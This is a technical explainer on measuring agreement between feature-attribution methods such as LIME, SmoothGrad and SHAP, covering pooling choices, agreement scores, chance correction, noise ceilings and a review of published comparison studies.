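The pixel values in each patch can be pooled by taking their sum or their mean. If a patch of 4,000 pixels has an average value of 0.01 and a patch of 500 pixels has an average of 0.05, their sums are 40 and 25, so the large patch ranks higher by sum and the small one by mean. A LIME coefficient measures the effect of a whole patch, so the sum is the closer counterpart.

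What one adds up also matters. In Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models, LIME multiplies each pixel's weight by the pixel's difference from its fill colour, whereas SmoothGrad returns only the weights. To get LIME's answer from SmoothGrad, one therefore has to multiply each weight by that difference before adding. The table shows two invented patches of four grey pixels each, with values 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. LIME fills both patches with their mean, 0.5.

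| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights on the four pixels | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum of SmoothGrad values | 0 | 4 |
| Sum of SmoothGrad magnitudes | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of SmoothGrad × (pixel − fill) | 1.2 | 0 |
| LIME's coefficient | 1.2 | 0 |

The plain sum ranks B first, using magnitudes gives a tie, and only the last pooling method matches LIME. The match would be looser for a deep network because of saturation and the other differences already described.

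Multiplying removes pixels that equal their fill colour from the SmoothGrad map. Smilkov and colleagues discuss a similar step, multiplying the map by the image itself. If black has the value 0, a black ball can never be highlighted in the result, and a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map that the gradients don't have. LIME also misses pixels that equal their fill colour, so removing them from SmoothGrad makes the methods more alike without making either more faithful.

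Multiplying by the difference from the fill is the better choice for checking whether the two methods give compatible accounts of the model. If the goal is to check whether two heatmaps would lead a reader to look at the same part of the picture, it is better to pool the map that the reader sees.

### Signs and units

If the SmoothGrad program squares its gradients or takes their absolute values, its output has no signs, so LIME's signs have to be removed too. Otherwise a patch with a LIME coefficient of −0.20 would count as a disagreement only because SmoothGrad's values can't be negative. The result also depends on whether the values in a patch are added before or after taking magnitudes. In patch A, adding first gives 0, and taking magnitudes first gives 4.

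Keeping the signs is more informative if the software allows it. The usual objection is that a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel value minus the fill value largely solves this if the fill is brighter than the ball, because both factors are then negative and their product is positive.

The units also differ. A LIME coefficient is a change in the output, and a raw SmoothGrad value is a change in the output per unit of pixel value. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) faced a similar problem in comparing LIME with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. On its tabular data, SHAP values were in units of probability and LIME coefficients were per standard deviation of the feature. The study divided each attribution by the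 sum of its absolute values before comparing sizes. A plain distance between two attributions needs this step, but the scores below don't, because multiplying a whole attribution by a positive constant leaves them unchanged.

### Eight scores and what they ignore

There is no standard agreement score. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, has a category for comparing one explanation method with another, which includes 19 papers and allows any suitable similarity measure. Krishna and colleagues proposed the first six scores in the table after interviewing data scientists about what they consider disagreement. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are general-purpose measures.

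In the table, $a$ and $b$ are the two attributions and $d$ is the number of features. Features are ranked by magnitude, so −0.20 ranks above 0.10, and $T_k(a)$ is the set of the top $k$ features of $a$. $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in $a$ and $b$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the means of $a$ and $b$.

| Score | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | $\lvert T_k(a) \cap T_k(b) \rvert / k$ | order, signs and sizes within the top $k$; everything below it |
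| Rank agreement | features in the same place in both top-$k$ lists, divided by $k$ | signs, sizes and near misses |
| Sign agreement | features in both top-$k$ sets with the same sign, divided by $k$ | order and sizes |
| Signed-rank agreement | features with the same place and the same sign in both top-$k$ lists, divided by $k$ | sizes and near misses |
| Spearman correlation | $1 - 6\sum_i \delta_i^2 / (d(d^2-1))$ if there are no ties | signs and sizes |
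| Pairwise rank agreement | share of the $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of features that both attributions put in the same order | signs and sizes |
| Pearson correlation | $\dfrac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$ | overall scale, and any constant added to all values |
| Cosine similarity | $\dfrac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}}$ | overall scale |

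Spearman, Pearson and cosine scores range from −1 to 1, and the others from 0 to 1. When features have equal magnitudes, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual convention and gives each the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. Spearman correlation is then the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

Rank agreement penalizes small shifts in rank more than the other measures do. If one method's top three patches are snow, trees, animal and the other's are sky, snow, trees, they share two of the three patches, but neither is in the same place, so rank agreement is 0. Feature agreement penalizes small shifts heavily only at the cut-off, where a patch in third place counts fully and a patch in fourth place doesn't count.

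Spearman correlation and pairwise agreement avoid the cut-off but treat all features alike. If only ten of an image's 72 patches matter, most pairs contain only patches that don't matter, and the order of those patches may be mostly sampling noise. Krishna and colleagues therefore let the user restrict both scores to a chosen set of features.

Pearson correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every attribution in an explanation, so it can be high even when two explanations disagree about a feature's sign. The attributions $(3, 2, 1)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$ have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, although the third feature is evidence for the class in the first and against it in the second. Their cosine similarity is only 0.38. Cosine similarity is usually the better choice for signed attributions because it takes into account where zero is.

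Scores based on sizes can contradict scores based on ranks. Schwarzschild and colleagues give an example of two attributions with a Pearson correlation of 1, to machine precision, but very different rankings. In another of their examples, the magnitudes are identical but the signs differ, which gives a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. It seems wise to report at least one score of each kind.

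The top-$k$ scores also depend on $k$. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 features. On news sentences, they used the top 11 words, about a quarter of the average sentence. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) chooses $k$ separately for each input. It also leaves out words that no method selected, because methods easily agree on irrelevant words and this would inflate its score.

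### A worked example

Suppose we divide the guitar photograph into five patches, explain "electric guitar" with both methods, and pool SmoothGrad's pixel values within each patch, keeping their signs. The numbers are invented.

| Patch | LIME | Pooled SmoothGrad | LIME rank | SmoothGrad rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fretboard | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| Guitar body | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | −0.20 | −0.10 | 3 | 4 |
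| Wall | 0.10 | −0.15 | 4 | 3 |
| Floor | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |

With $k = 3$, LIME's top set is fretboard, body and dog, and SmoothGrad's is body, fretboard and wall. They share two patches, so feature agreement is $2/3 \approx 0.67$. Both methods give the shared patches positive scores, so sign agreement is also 0.67. Neither shared patch has the same rank in both sets, so rank agreement and signed-rank agreement are 0.

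The rank differences are −1, 1, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. Spearman correlation is therefore $1 - 6 \cdot 4/(5 \cdot 24) = 0.80$. The methods disagree on the order of two of the ten pairs of patches (fretboard and body, dog and wall), so pairwise rank agreement is also 0.80.

The cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the paired values, 0.241, divided by the product of the two lists' Euclidean lengths, which gives $0.241/(0.626 \times 0.525) \approx 0.73$. Subtracting each list's mean first (0.15 and 0.084) gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.69.

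| Score | Value | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.20 |
| Signed-rank agreement | 0 | 0.20 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cosine, signed | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Pearson, signed | 0.69 | 0 |

The scores for the same two explanations thus range from 0 to 0.80. Dropping the signs raises the cosine to 0.82 and lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.51.

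### The chance level

The last column is the *chance level*, the average score after randomly shuffling SmoothGrad's five values among the patches. For feature agreement, the chance level is $k/d$, because each of LIME's top $k$ features has a probability of $k/d$ of being in a random set of $k$ features. Here it is $3/5 = 0.60$.

A feature agreement of 0.67 means little when each explanation selects three of five patches. Any two such sets share at least one patch, and random sets share two or more in 70% of cases. With the top 5 of 7 features, as on COMPAS, random sets score 0.71 on average, and the score can't fall below 0.60.

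The Spearman correlation of 0.80 is stronger evidence, since only 8 of the 120 possible orderings would score at least that high. The rank agreement of 0 is weak evidence that the explanations disagree, because more than half of all random orderings produce it.

For the cosine, the chance level is $d\,\bar a\,\bar b$ divided by the product of the two lengths. This is 0.19 with signs but 0.64 without them, because lists without negative numbers always point in broadly the same direction. An unsigned cosine of 0.82 is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

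Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, warn that people sometimes read agreement scores as though 0.5 were a natural midpoint. Among the eight scores here, that is right only for pairwise rank agreement. Their own subject is whether attributions for DNA models highlight known motifs, the short patterns to which particular proteins bind. They rescale each score $s$ by its chance level $\pi$:

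$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

The rescaled score is 0 at chance and 1 when the original score is perfect. The feature agreement of 0.67 becomes $(0.67 - 0.60)/0.40 \approx 0.17$. Han and Kim advise treating slightly negative values only as a sign that the attribution was uninformative.

They also found that the chance level of their overlap score varied 3.6-fold across 268 proteins, purely because the motifs differed in length, so the raw scores weren't comparable. For images, the chance level varies with the number of patches. For the top five patches, it is 0.17 if LIME cuts the image into 30 patches and 0.05 if LIME cuts it into 100. Each image's score therefore needs its own correction for chance before the scores are averaged.

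Chance levels are easy to get wrong. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with pooled integrated gradients using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared patches by the number of distinct patches across both sets. With about 60 patches per image, they correctly give a chance level of 0.05 for the top five, but their figure of 0.06 for the top ten should be about 0.09.

Even a correctly computed $k/d$ can underestimate chance agreement, since it assumes that every feature is equally likely to rank in the top $k$. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, and large patches tend to get large values from both LIME and summed gradients. Two methods could therefore both favour central or large patches and agree above $k/d$ without having picked up anything specific to the image. In Han and Kim's data, motifs tended to lie near the centre, which raised the chance level by a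 factor of 1.6 to 2.0.

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of models that read heart ultrasounds, argues for measuring the chance level by sending random maps through the same pipeline as the real ones. It found that even uninformative maps have structure, which differs between architectures. For LIME and SmoothGrad, one could take SmoothGrad's map of a different photograph, pool it into the patches of the photograph being explained, and score it against that photograph's LIME map. Repeating this with many photographs gives a chance level that includes the effect of the preference for central and large patches.

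Some published agreement scores are no higher than pseudo-random selection would produce. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) used a threshold to decide how many words each method selects. For two gradient-based methods, one such threshold selected about seven words on average, which raised the agreement expected from pseudo-random selection. Their actual agreement with other methods was no higher than that expected level.

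### The noise ceiling

Two methods can also score low because each is noisy. Both rely on random samples, so a second run gives somewhat different numbers. A LIME coefficient is roughly the difference between two averages over about 500 images each. If the class score varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 for reasons unrelated to the patch, the coefficient's standard error is about $2 \times 0.2/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.013$. Patches whose coefficients differ by less than that will often swap ranks between runs.

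*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such noise with SHAP, which also relies on sampling. A model refused a loan with high confidence. The first run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second, on the same model and applicant, ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. The two lists had no feature in common, so feature agreement at $k = 3$ between the two SHAP runs was 0.

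Running each method several times with different random seeds and scoring the runs against each other shows how much its explanations vary by chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* does this for every pair of seeds and counts a change in an attribution as large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes that come from a new seed alone.

For Pearson correlation, there is a formula for the *noise ceiling*, the highest score that two methods can be expected to reach. Suppose that each run equals the method's long-run average plus an independent error. The errors add to the variance of each attribution but not to the covariance between the two, so they shrink the correlation. If $r_L$ is the correlation between two LIME runs and $r_S$ the correlation between two SmoothGrad runs (their *reliabilities*), then approximately

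$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_L\, r_S}.$$

If LIME has a reliability of 0.6 and SmoothGrad 0.9, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.54} \approx 0.73$, even if the two methods would agree perfectly given unlimited samples. The Pearson correlation of 0.69 in the worked example would then be close to this ceiling. A single image can land above the ceiling because a correlation over five patches is imprecise. The ceiling is higher than LIME's reliability because two LIME runs both contain LIME's noise, whereas a LIME run and a SmoothGrad run contain it only once.

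Averaging several runs raises the ceiling, because the average of $m$ runs has reliability $m r/(1 + (m-1) r)$. Averaging four LIME runs raises their reliability from 0.6 to 0.86 and the ceiling from 0.73 to 0.88. This is practical for a few photographs but not always for a whole test set. One configuration that Hwang and colleagues tested took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases once, and they needed five runs.

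The formula fails if the errors aren't independent, for instance if both methods use the same noisy copies of the image. It also accounts only for randomness that changes between runs. If LIME keeps the same patches every time, the reliability doesn't measure how much the attribution depends on where the patch boundaries lie. The formula doesn't apply to the top-$k$ scores. For those, the practical option is to report each method's score against its own reruns alongside the score between the two methods.

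Krishna and colleagues reduced sampling noise in advance by increasing the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing much. On COMPAS, this took 3,000 samples for LIME and 1,500 for SmoothGrad, for which 50 is usually recommended. However, they measured the change by Euclidean distance, which Hwang and colleagues found can be small even when the top features change places. A convergence check should therefore use the same score as the final comparison.

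### Averaging over many images

Each score applies to only one image, so studies usually report an average over a test set. It is safer to score each image and then average the scores. Averaging the attributions first, which is possible for tabular data where the features are the same in every row, can give a very different result.

Suppose that LIME gives $(1, 0)$ for one case and $(0, 1)$ for another, and SmoothGrad gives the reverse. The cosine is 0 in both cases, but both methods average to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the cosine of the averages is 1. Averaging can also lower the cosine. If LIME gives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$, and SmoothGrad gives $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the cosine is 1 in both cases, but the cosine of the averages is only 0.20.

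An average score also needs a measure of spread, which a standard error doesn't provide. For a neural network on COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues report average scores with standard errors of at most 0.009. They averaged over 1,482 defendants, so a standard error of 0.009 corresponds to a standard deviation of $0.009 \times \sqrt{1482} \approx 0.35$ between defendants. The average is precise, but the agreement for any one defendant can be far from it. A histogram, or at least the quartiles, would show this variation.

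### Agreement as a measure of interpretability

Zhang, Chen and Tian (2025), in *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, use an agreement score to grade the model instead of the explanations. They trained four kinds of model to predict which of 6,471 bond issuers would default the following year (only 50 did), from 16 features such as income growth and the liquidity ratio. For each model, they averaged LIME's and SHAP's attributions separately over the test set and used the cosine between the two averages as the measure of the model's interpretability.

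The table shows their cosines and each model's AUC, the probability that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (random guessing gives 0.5). The last column is a new calculation, the Spearman correlation between the same averages when they are ranked by magnitude.

| Model | Cosine | AUC | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
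| Decision tree | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| XGBoost (trees that correct one another's errors) | −0.02 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Zhang and colleagues see the order of the cosines as support for their measure because it matches the common view that simple models are more interpretable. They hypothesize that LIME and SHAP should be consistent if a model is interpretable. But using the cosine to measure interpretability also requires the converse, that a model is interpretable if LIME and SHAP are consistent.

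An agreement score is not a reliable measure of how easy a model is to understand. The function $f = 5x_1 + x_2$ from the previous section is easy to understand, but its SmoothGrad and masking attributions at $(0.1, 1)$, $(5, 1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ respectively, have a cosine of only 0.61. A huge network that is nearly linear around the cases being explained could score close to 1 and still be hard to understand.

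A single large value can also dominate the cosine. In SHAP's averages for the logistic regression, income growth has a value of 23.48 and the next largest feature has −3.73. Income growth accounts for 97% of the sum of the squared values, so the cosine mostly measures how much weight LIME gives to that feature. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks of the values, is 0.80 for the same averages. It also puts the random forest ahead of the decision tree, so the order of the models depends partly on the choice of score.

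Zhang and colleagues describe the logistic regression's explanations as strongly consistent in direction, but in their tables LIME and SHAP give the same sign for only 8 of the 16 features, as many as one would expect by chance. Averaging is probably a large part of the reason. For a linear model, the usual version of SHAP gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average of some reference data. These values are positive for some issuers and negative for others, so they cancel almost completely when averaged over a test set that resembles the reference data. The remainder depends largely on outliers and on which issuers happened to be in the test set.

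I wouldn't use this measure to choose between models. The logistic regression would score highest because of a cosine that comes mostly from one feature, yet it is by far the worst of the four at spotting defaults.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which asks among other things for the explained output, the definition of a feature, any change to the values before display, and the random seeds. For an agreement score between LIME and SmoothGrad on images, a reader needs at least the following:

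- the model, the class, and whether both methods explain the logit or the probability
- LIME's segmentation algorithm, number of patches, fill colour and number of samples
- SmoothGrad's noise level, with its units, and number of noisy copies
- how pixels became patch values, by sum or by mean, and whether with multiplication by the difference from the fill
- whether signs count and, if not, at which step they were dropped
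- the formula of each score, with $k$, the number of features and the rule for ties
- the chance level, and whether it comes from a formula, from shuffling or from unrelated maps
- the score of each method against its own reruns, and the number of seeds
- the number of images, the average score and the spread between images

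## How far attribution methods agree in published tests

Published agreement scores for attribution methods range from 0.001 to above 0.9. Much of that spread comes from the researchers' choice of methods, features and score, so a figure from one study can't be applied directly to another.

Schwarzschild and colleagues report that, for a network with ordinary training on tabular data, LIME and SmoothGrad have a pairwise rank agreement of 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

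The broadest comparison is by Krishna and colleagues, who tested six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the feature's value), Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP works like LIME but weights the masked samples so that its coefficients estimate SHAP values. The data were COMPAS, German Credit (1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each), news sentences and photographs. The models were logistic regression, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and three kinds of neural network.

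*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five methods on two language models, a BiLSTM (an older design that reads text word by word in both directions) and DistilBERT (a small transformer). The methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input), and two versions of SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of feature pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Without ties, $\tau$ is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so the 56% for LIME and SmoothGrad corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.12.

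The table compares some of the main results with chance. The first row is from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the last two are from Neely and colleagues, and the rest are from Krishna and colleagues. The last column applies the correction for chance from the previous section.

| Methods | Data and score | Value | Chance level | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SmoothGrad | tabular data, pairwise rank agreement | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
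| Gradient and gradient × input | news, feature agreement on the top 11 words | 0.61 | about 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Most pairs | news, rank agreement on the top 11 words | under 0.10 | about 0.02 | under 0.08 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | photographs, pairwise rank agreement over regions | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | photographs, Spearman correlation over pixels | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |
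| Average over pairs | BiLSTM, Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Average over pairs | DistilBERT, Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues began with half-hour interviews of 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. These shares are probably higher than among data scientists in general, because the team recruited through the companies' explainable-AI groups and mailing lists.

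Twenty-one of the 25 counted a different set of top features as disagreement. Nineteen counted a different sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another, and said that only the first explanation would make the prediction trustworthy.

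Nearly all of the people Krishna and colleagues interviewed (24) thought that the attribution values themselves weren't comparable between methods, so all six scores the team built from the interviews use ranks, signs or sets of top features.

### Related methods agree more

On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs agreed less. Krishna and colleagues found this pattern for every score and every number of top features they tried.

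The four methods divide along the earlier distinction between sensitivity and contribution. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two estimate contribution by also multiplying the gradient by the feature's value or its distance from a reference. All four use gradients, so sorting methods only into "gradient" and "masking" would miss this difference.

Neely and colleagues also found that related methods agree more in language models. On DistilBERT, $\tau$ ranged across datasets from 0.39 to 0.55 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, and from 0.45 to 0.60 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. It was only 0.04 to 0.18 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, although both are meant to estimate the same Shapley values. Agreement depended more on the underlying algorithm than on the quantity being estimated. For this reason, they left each method's comparison with its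 own SHAP version out of their averages.

No other method in that test was closely related to LIME. LIME's $\tau$ with Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.21 to 0.65 on the BiLSTM and from 0.11 to 0.29 on DistilBERT. Its $\tau$ with DeepLIFT was 0.003 on DistilBERT with question pairs from Quora.

Methods that work in similar ways don't always agree. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit linear models to masked inputs, but on the news sentences LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.27 with the other five methods, while KernelSHAP had 0.11. Krishna and colleagues used 500 masked copies of each sentence for both. Sampling noise may have lowered KernelSHAP's correlation more, though they didn't test this.

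### The number of features

On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for their other four scores. Chance alone would produce that pattern, because with the top 5 of 7 features, unrelated attributions average 0.71 on feature agreement, 0.50 on pairwise rank agreement, 0.36 on sign agreement (if signs are random), 0.14 on rank agreement, 0.07 on signed-rank agreement and 0 on Spearman correlation.

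Their threshold for a "non-trivial" disagreement, which is 0.75 for every score except the Spearman correlation (0.50), has the same problem. On COMPAS, correcting for chance reduces a feature agreement of 0.75 to 0.13, but a rank agreement of 0.75 only to 0.71. Two methods could therefore pass the threshold on feature agreement while barely agreeing more than chance would predict, yet miss it on rank agreement when they agree far more than that.

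The Spearman correlations are easier to interpret because their chance level is zero. They varied widely between defendants. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, Krishna and colleagues found negative correlations for several defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other.

Rank agreement on COMPAS also fell as the comparison included more of the top features. Chance can't explain the drop, because random rankings would give an average rank agreement of 1/7 whether the comparison covered two features or all seven. The methods apparently agree more on which feature ranks first than on the order of the rest.

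Rank agreement was even lower on German Credit. Krishna and colleagues suggest that its 20 features allow more possible rankings, which makes a match less likely. The drop therefore reflects the score as much as the methods, since the chance level falls from 1/7 to 1/20. They saw no drastic change between datasets with 7 and 128 features when they used Spearman correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features. The exception was that LIME and KernelSHAP had a much lower rank correlation with the other methods on the 128-feature dataset. Noise is again a plausible cause, because more features mean more coefficients to estimate from the masked samples.

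The news results look worse than they are for a similar reason. Rank agreement gives no credit for a top word that two methods share but rank differently, yet Krishna and colleagues describe a score under 0.1 as disagreement on more than 90% of the top words. With about 44 words in an average sentence, a score of 0.1 would be roughly four times the chance level. That is still low, but feature agreement better measures how much the chosen words overlap. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer rank agreement with partial credit for near misses, and the scores rose, as expected, since partial credit can never lower a score.

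### Regions and pixels in photographs

The two photograph rows in the table differ in both the features and the methods. LIME and KernelSHAP explained regions, and the gradient methods explained pixels. The rows therefore don't establish that methods in general agree about regions and disagree about pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the granularity of the features may matter a great deal, and it may, but they didn't test it separately from the choice of methods. The final version of their study, published in a journal in 2024, keeps this split in its appendix.

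The regions were also unusually easy to rank. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but it classified 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, where people have outlined the objects by hand. Krishna and colleagues used those outlines as the regions, so a photograph usually has just a few, compared with the 72 patches in the earlier LIME example. Three regions can be hidden or shown in only eight combinations, so the 100 masked copies per photograph would cover practically all of them. LIME and KernelSHAP would then fit similar linear models to the same eight outputs. A Spearman correlation of 0.90 is therefore expected, and it doesn't show that the two methods would agree as well on 72 patches.

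Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed on COMPAS, with only seven features, so pixels alone can't explain their score of 0.001 on photographs. Pixels probably contribute, though, because Krishna and colleagues also found little or no agreement on photographs between the other gradient methods, including pairs that agreed strongly on COMPAS. Adding up each method's pixel values within the same hand-drawn regions and scoring the pairs again would show how much of the disagreement is fine-grained noise.

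A more recent comparison suggests that coarse features aren't enough for agreement. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, ICCV workshop, 2025) applied several methods to a ResNet-50, including Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. The paper measured the overlap between two heatmaps as the area both highlight divided by the area at least one highlights. On PASCAL VOC, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, and other pairs had similarly low values. Grad-CAM tended to mark one distinctive part of an object, while LIME could mark a completely different region or several scattered ones.

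An overlap of 0.4 could be close to chance or well above it, depending on how much of the picture each method highlights. Two unrelated heatmaps would have an overlap of about 0.33 if each covered half of the picture, and about 0.11 if each covered a fifth.

### Ranks or values

A score based on the full ranking gives unimportant features a large influence. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a longer version of their workshop paper, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show this with a sentence from a film review. Nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", and the heatmaps looked much alike, but the average $\tau$ was 0.01.

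Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that Pearson correlation is a better score than Kendall's $\tau$. In their invented example, two attributions explain why a model finds "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" positive. The first gives "great" a value of 1.00 and the other six words values from 0.01 to 0.06. The second gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same six small values in reverse order. A reader would call these the same explanation. Their Pearson correlation is 0.99, but Kendall's $\tau$ is −0.43 because 15 of the 21 pairs of words are in the opposite order.

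The value for "great" produces nearly all of the Pearson correlation here, which is the same weakness the cosine had for the bond issuers. Without "great", the correlation would be exactly −1. This dependence on one word is not a problem in this sentence, because the other words hardly matter.

In tests with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and their SHAP versions, Jukić and colleagues got consistently higher values from Pearson than from Kendall. They take this as a sign that Kendall's $\tau$ punishes trivial differences in rank. But the two scores have different scales. For normally distributed values, the relation is

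$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r,$$

so a Pearson correlation $r$ of 0.31 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.20. On DistilBERT and a dataset of subjective and objective film snippets, they measured 0.31 and 0.18. Nearly all of that gap would exist without any trivial reshuffling of ranks. Their argument looks stronger for long film reviews, in which most words matter little. There, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 on the BiLSTM and a $\tau$ of 0.28, when the formula gives 0.41.

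Agreement on DistilBERT remains low with other scores. Jukić and colleagues measured average Pearson correlations of only 0.28 to 0.36 for this model, and Neely and colleagues report similar results with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall.

Attention weights are the numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each word. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that these weights aren't explanations, partly because they correlated weakly with established attributions. Neely and colleagues also found weak correlations between attention and the established methods, with an average $\tau$ of 0.17. On DistilBERT, however, the established methods agreed with one another no better than with attention. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't grade an explanation by its correlation with methods that don't correlate with one another.

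### The task, the model and the example

The same two methods can get very different agreement scores on nominally the same task. Neely and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients on a BiLSTM trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and got a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.87. Jukić and colleagues used the same methods, model design, dataset and measure, and got 0.35. The two groups started from different pretrained word vectors, and one explained 500 test sentences while the other explained the whole test set. It isn't clear that either difference is enough to explain the gap. Until somebody explains it, a single published score for a pair of methods deserves little weight.

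Agreement also varied with the kind of task. On the BiLSTM, average agreement between methods (including attention) was 0.42 when the model judged one text and 0.23 when it compared two, for example to decide whether one sentence implies another. Neely and colleagues point out that people would also struggle to rank words by importance when comparing texts, because it's hard to say which of two contradictory words is more important.

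Jukić and colleagues also changed the agreement by adding a training penalty that keeps the network's internal representation of each word close to the word's original vector. On DistilBERT, the average Pearson correlation rose to between 0.51 and 0.60, with almost no loss of accuracy. The methods stayed the same, so some of the original disagreement must have depended on the model.

Their most surprising result is that the methods agreed less about easy texts than about ambiguous ones. They called a text easy if the model classified it correctly in all five rounds of training, ambiguous if it did so in two or three, and hard if it never did. The average Pearson correlation between methods was 0.24 to 0.34 for easy texts, 0.36 to 0.50 for ambiguous ones and 0.30 to 0.40 for hard ones, depending on the dataset.

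Jukić and colleagues think that an easy text contains many clues, any one of which is enough to classify it, so small changes barely affect the prediction. They found smaller gradients around texts that the model classified with confidence. This is the same saturation problem as in the example of the clearly visible fretboard. They didn't test SmoothGrad or LIME, which was too slow for their full test sets. But if their explanation is right, those two methods should also tend to disagree most about the photographs that are easiest for a network to classify, and a test set full of such photographs would lower their average score.

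### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed each of 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on COMPAS. The participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases.

The 68% figure is hard to interpret because Krishna and colleagues contradict themselves about how they selected examples. In the main text, they report choosing examples with high disagreement, but in the appendix they report choosing the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods. If the main text is right, the figure is partly a result of the selection. The participants' judgements still fit the pattern among related methods. Everyone who saw the plain gradient next to SmoothGrad thought the two at least mostly agreed, and everyone who saw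 the plain gradient next to Integrated Gradients thought they disagreed.

When participants saw a disagreement, they picked neither explanation in 38% of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in only 7%. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness. In a further 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data, often without giving any other reason.

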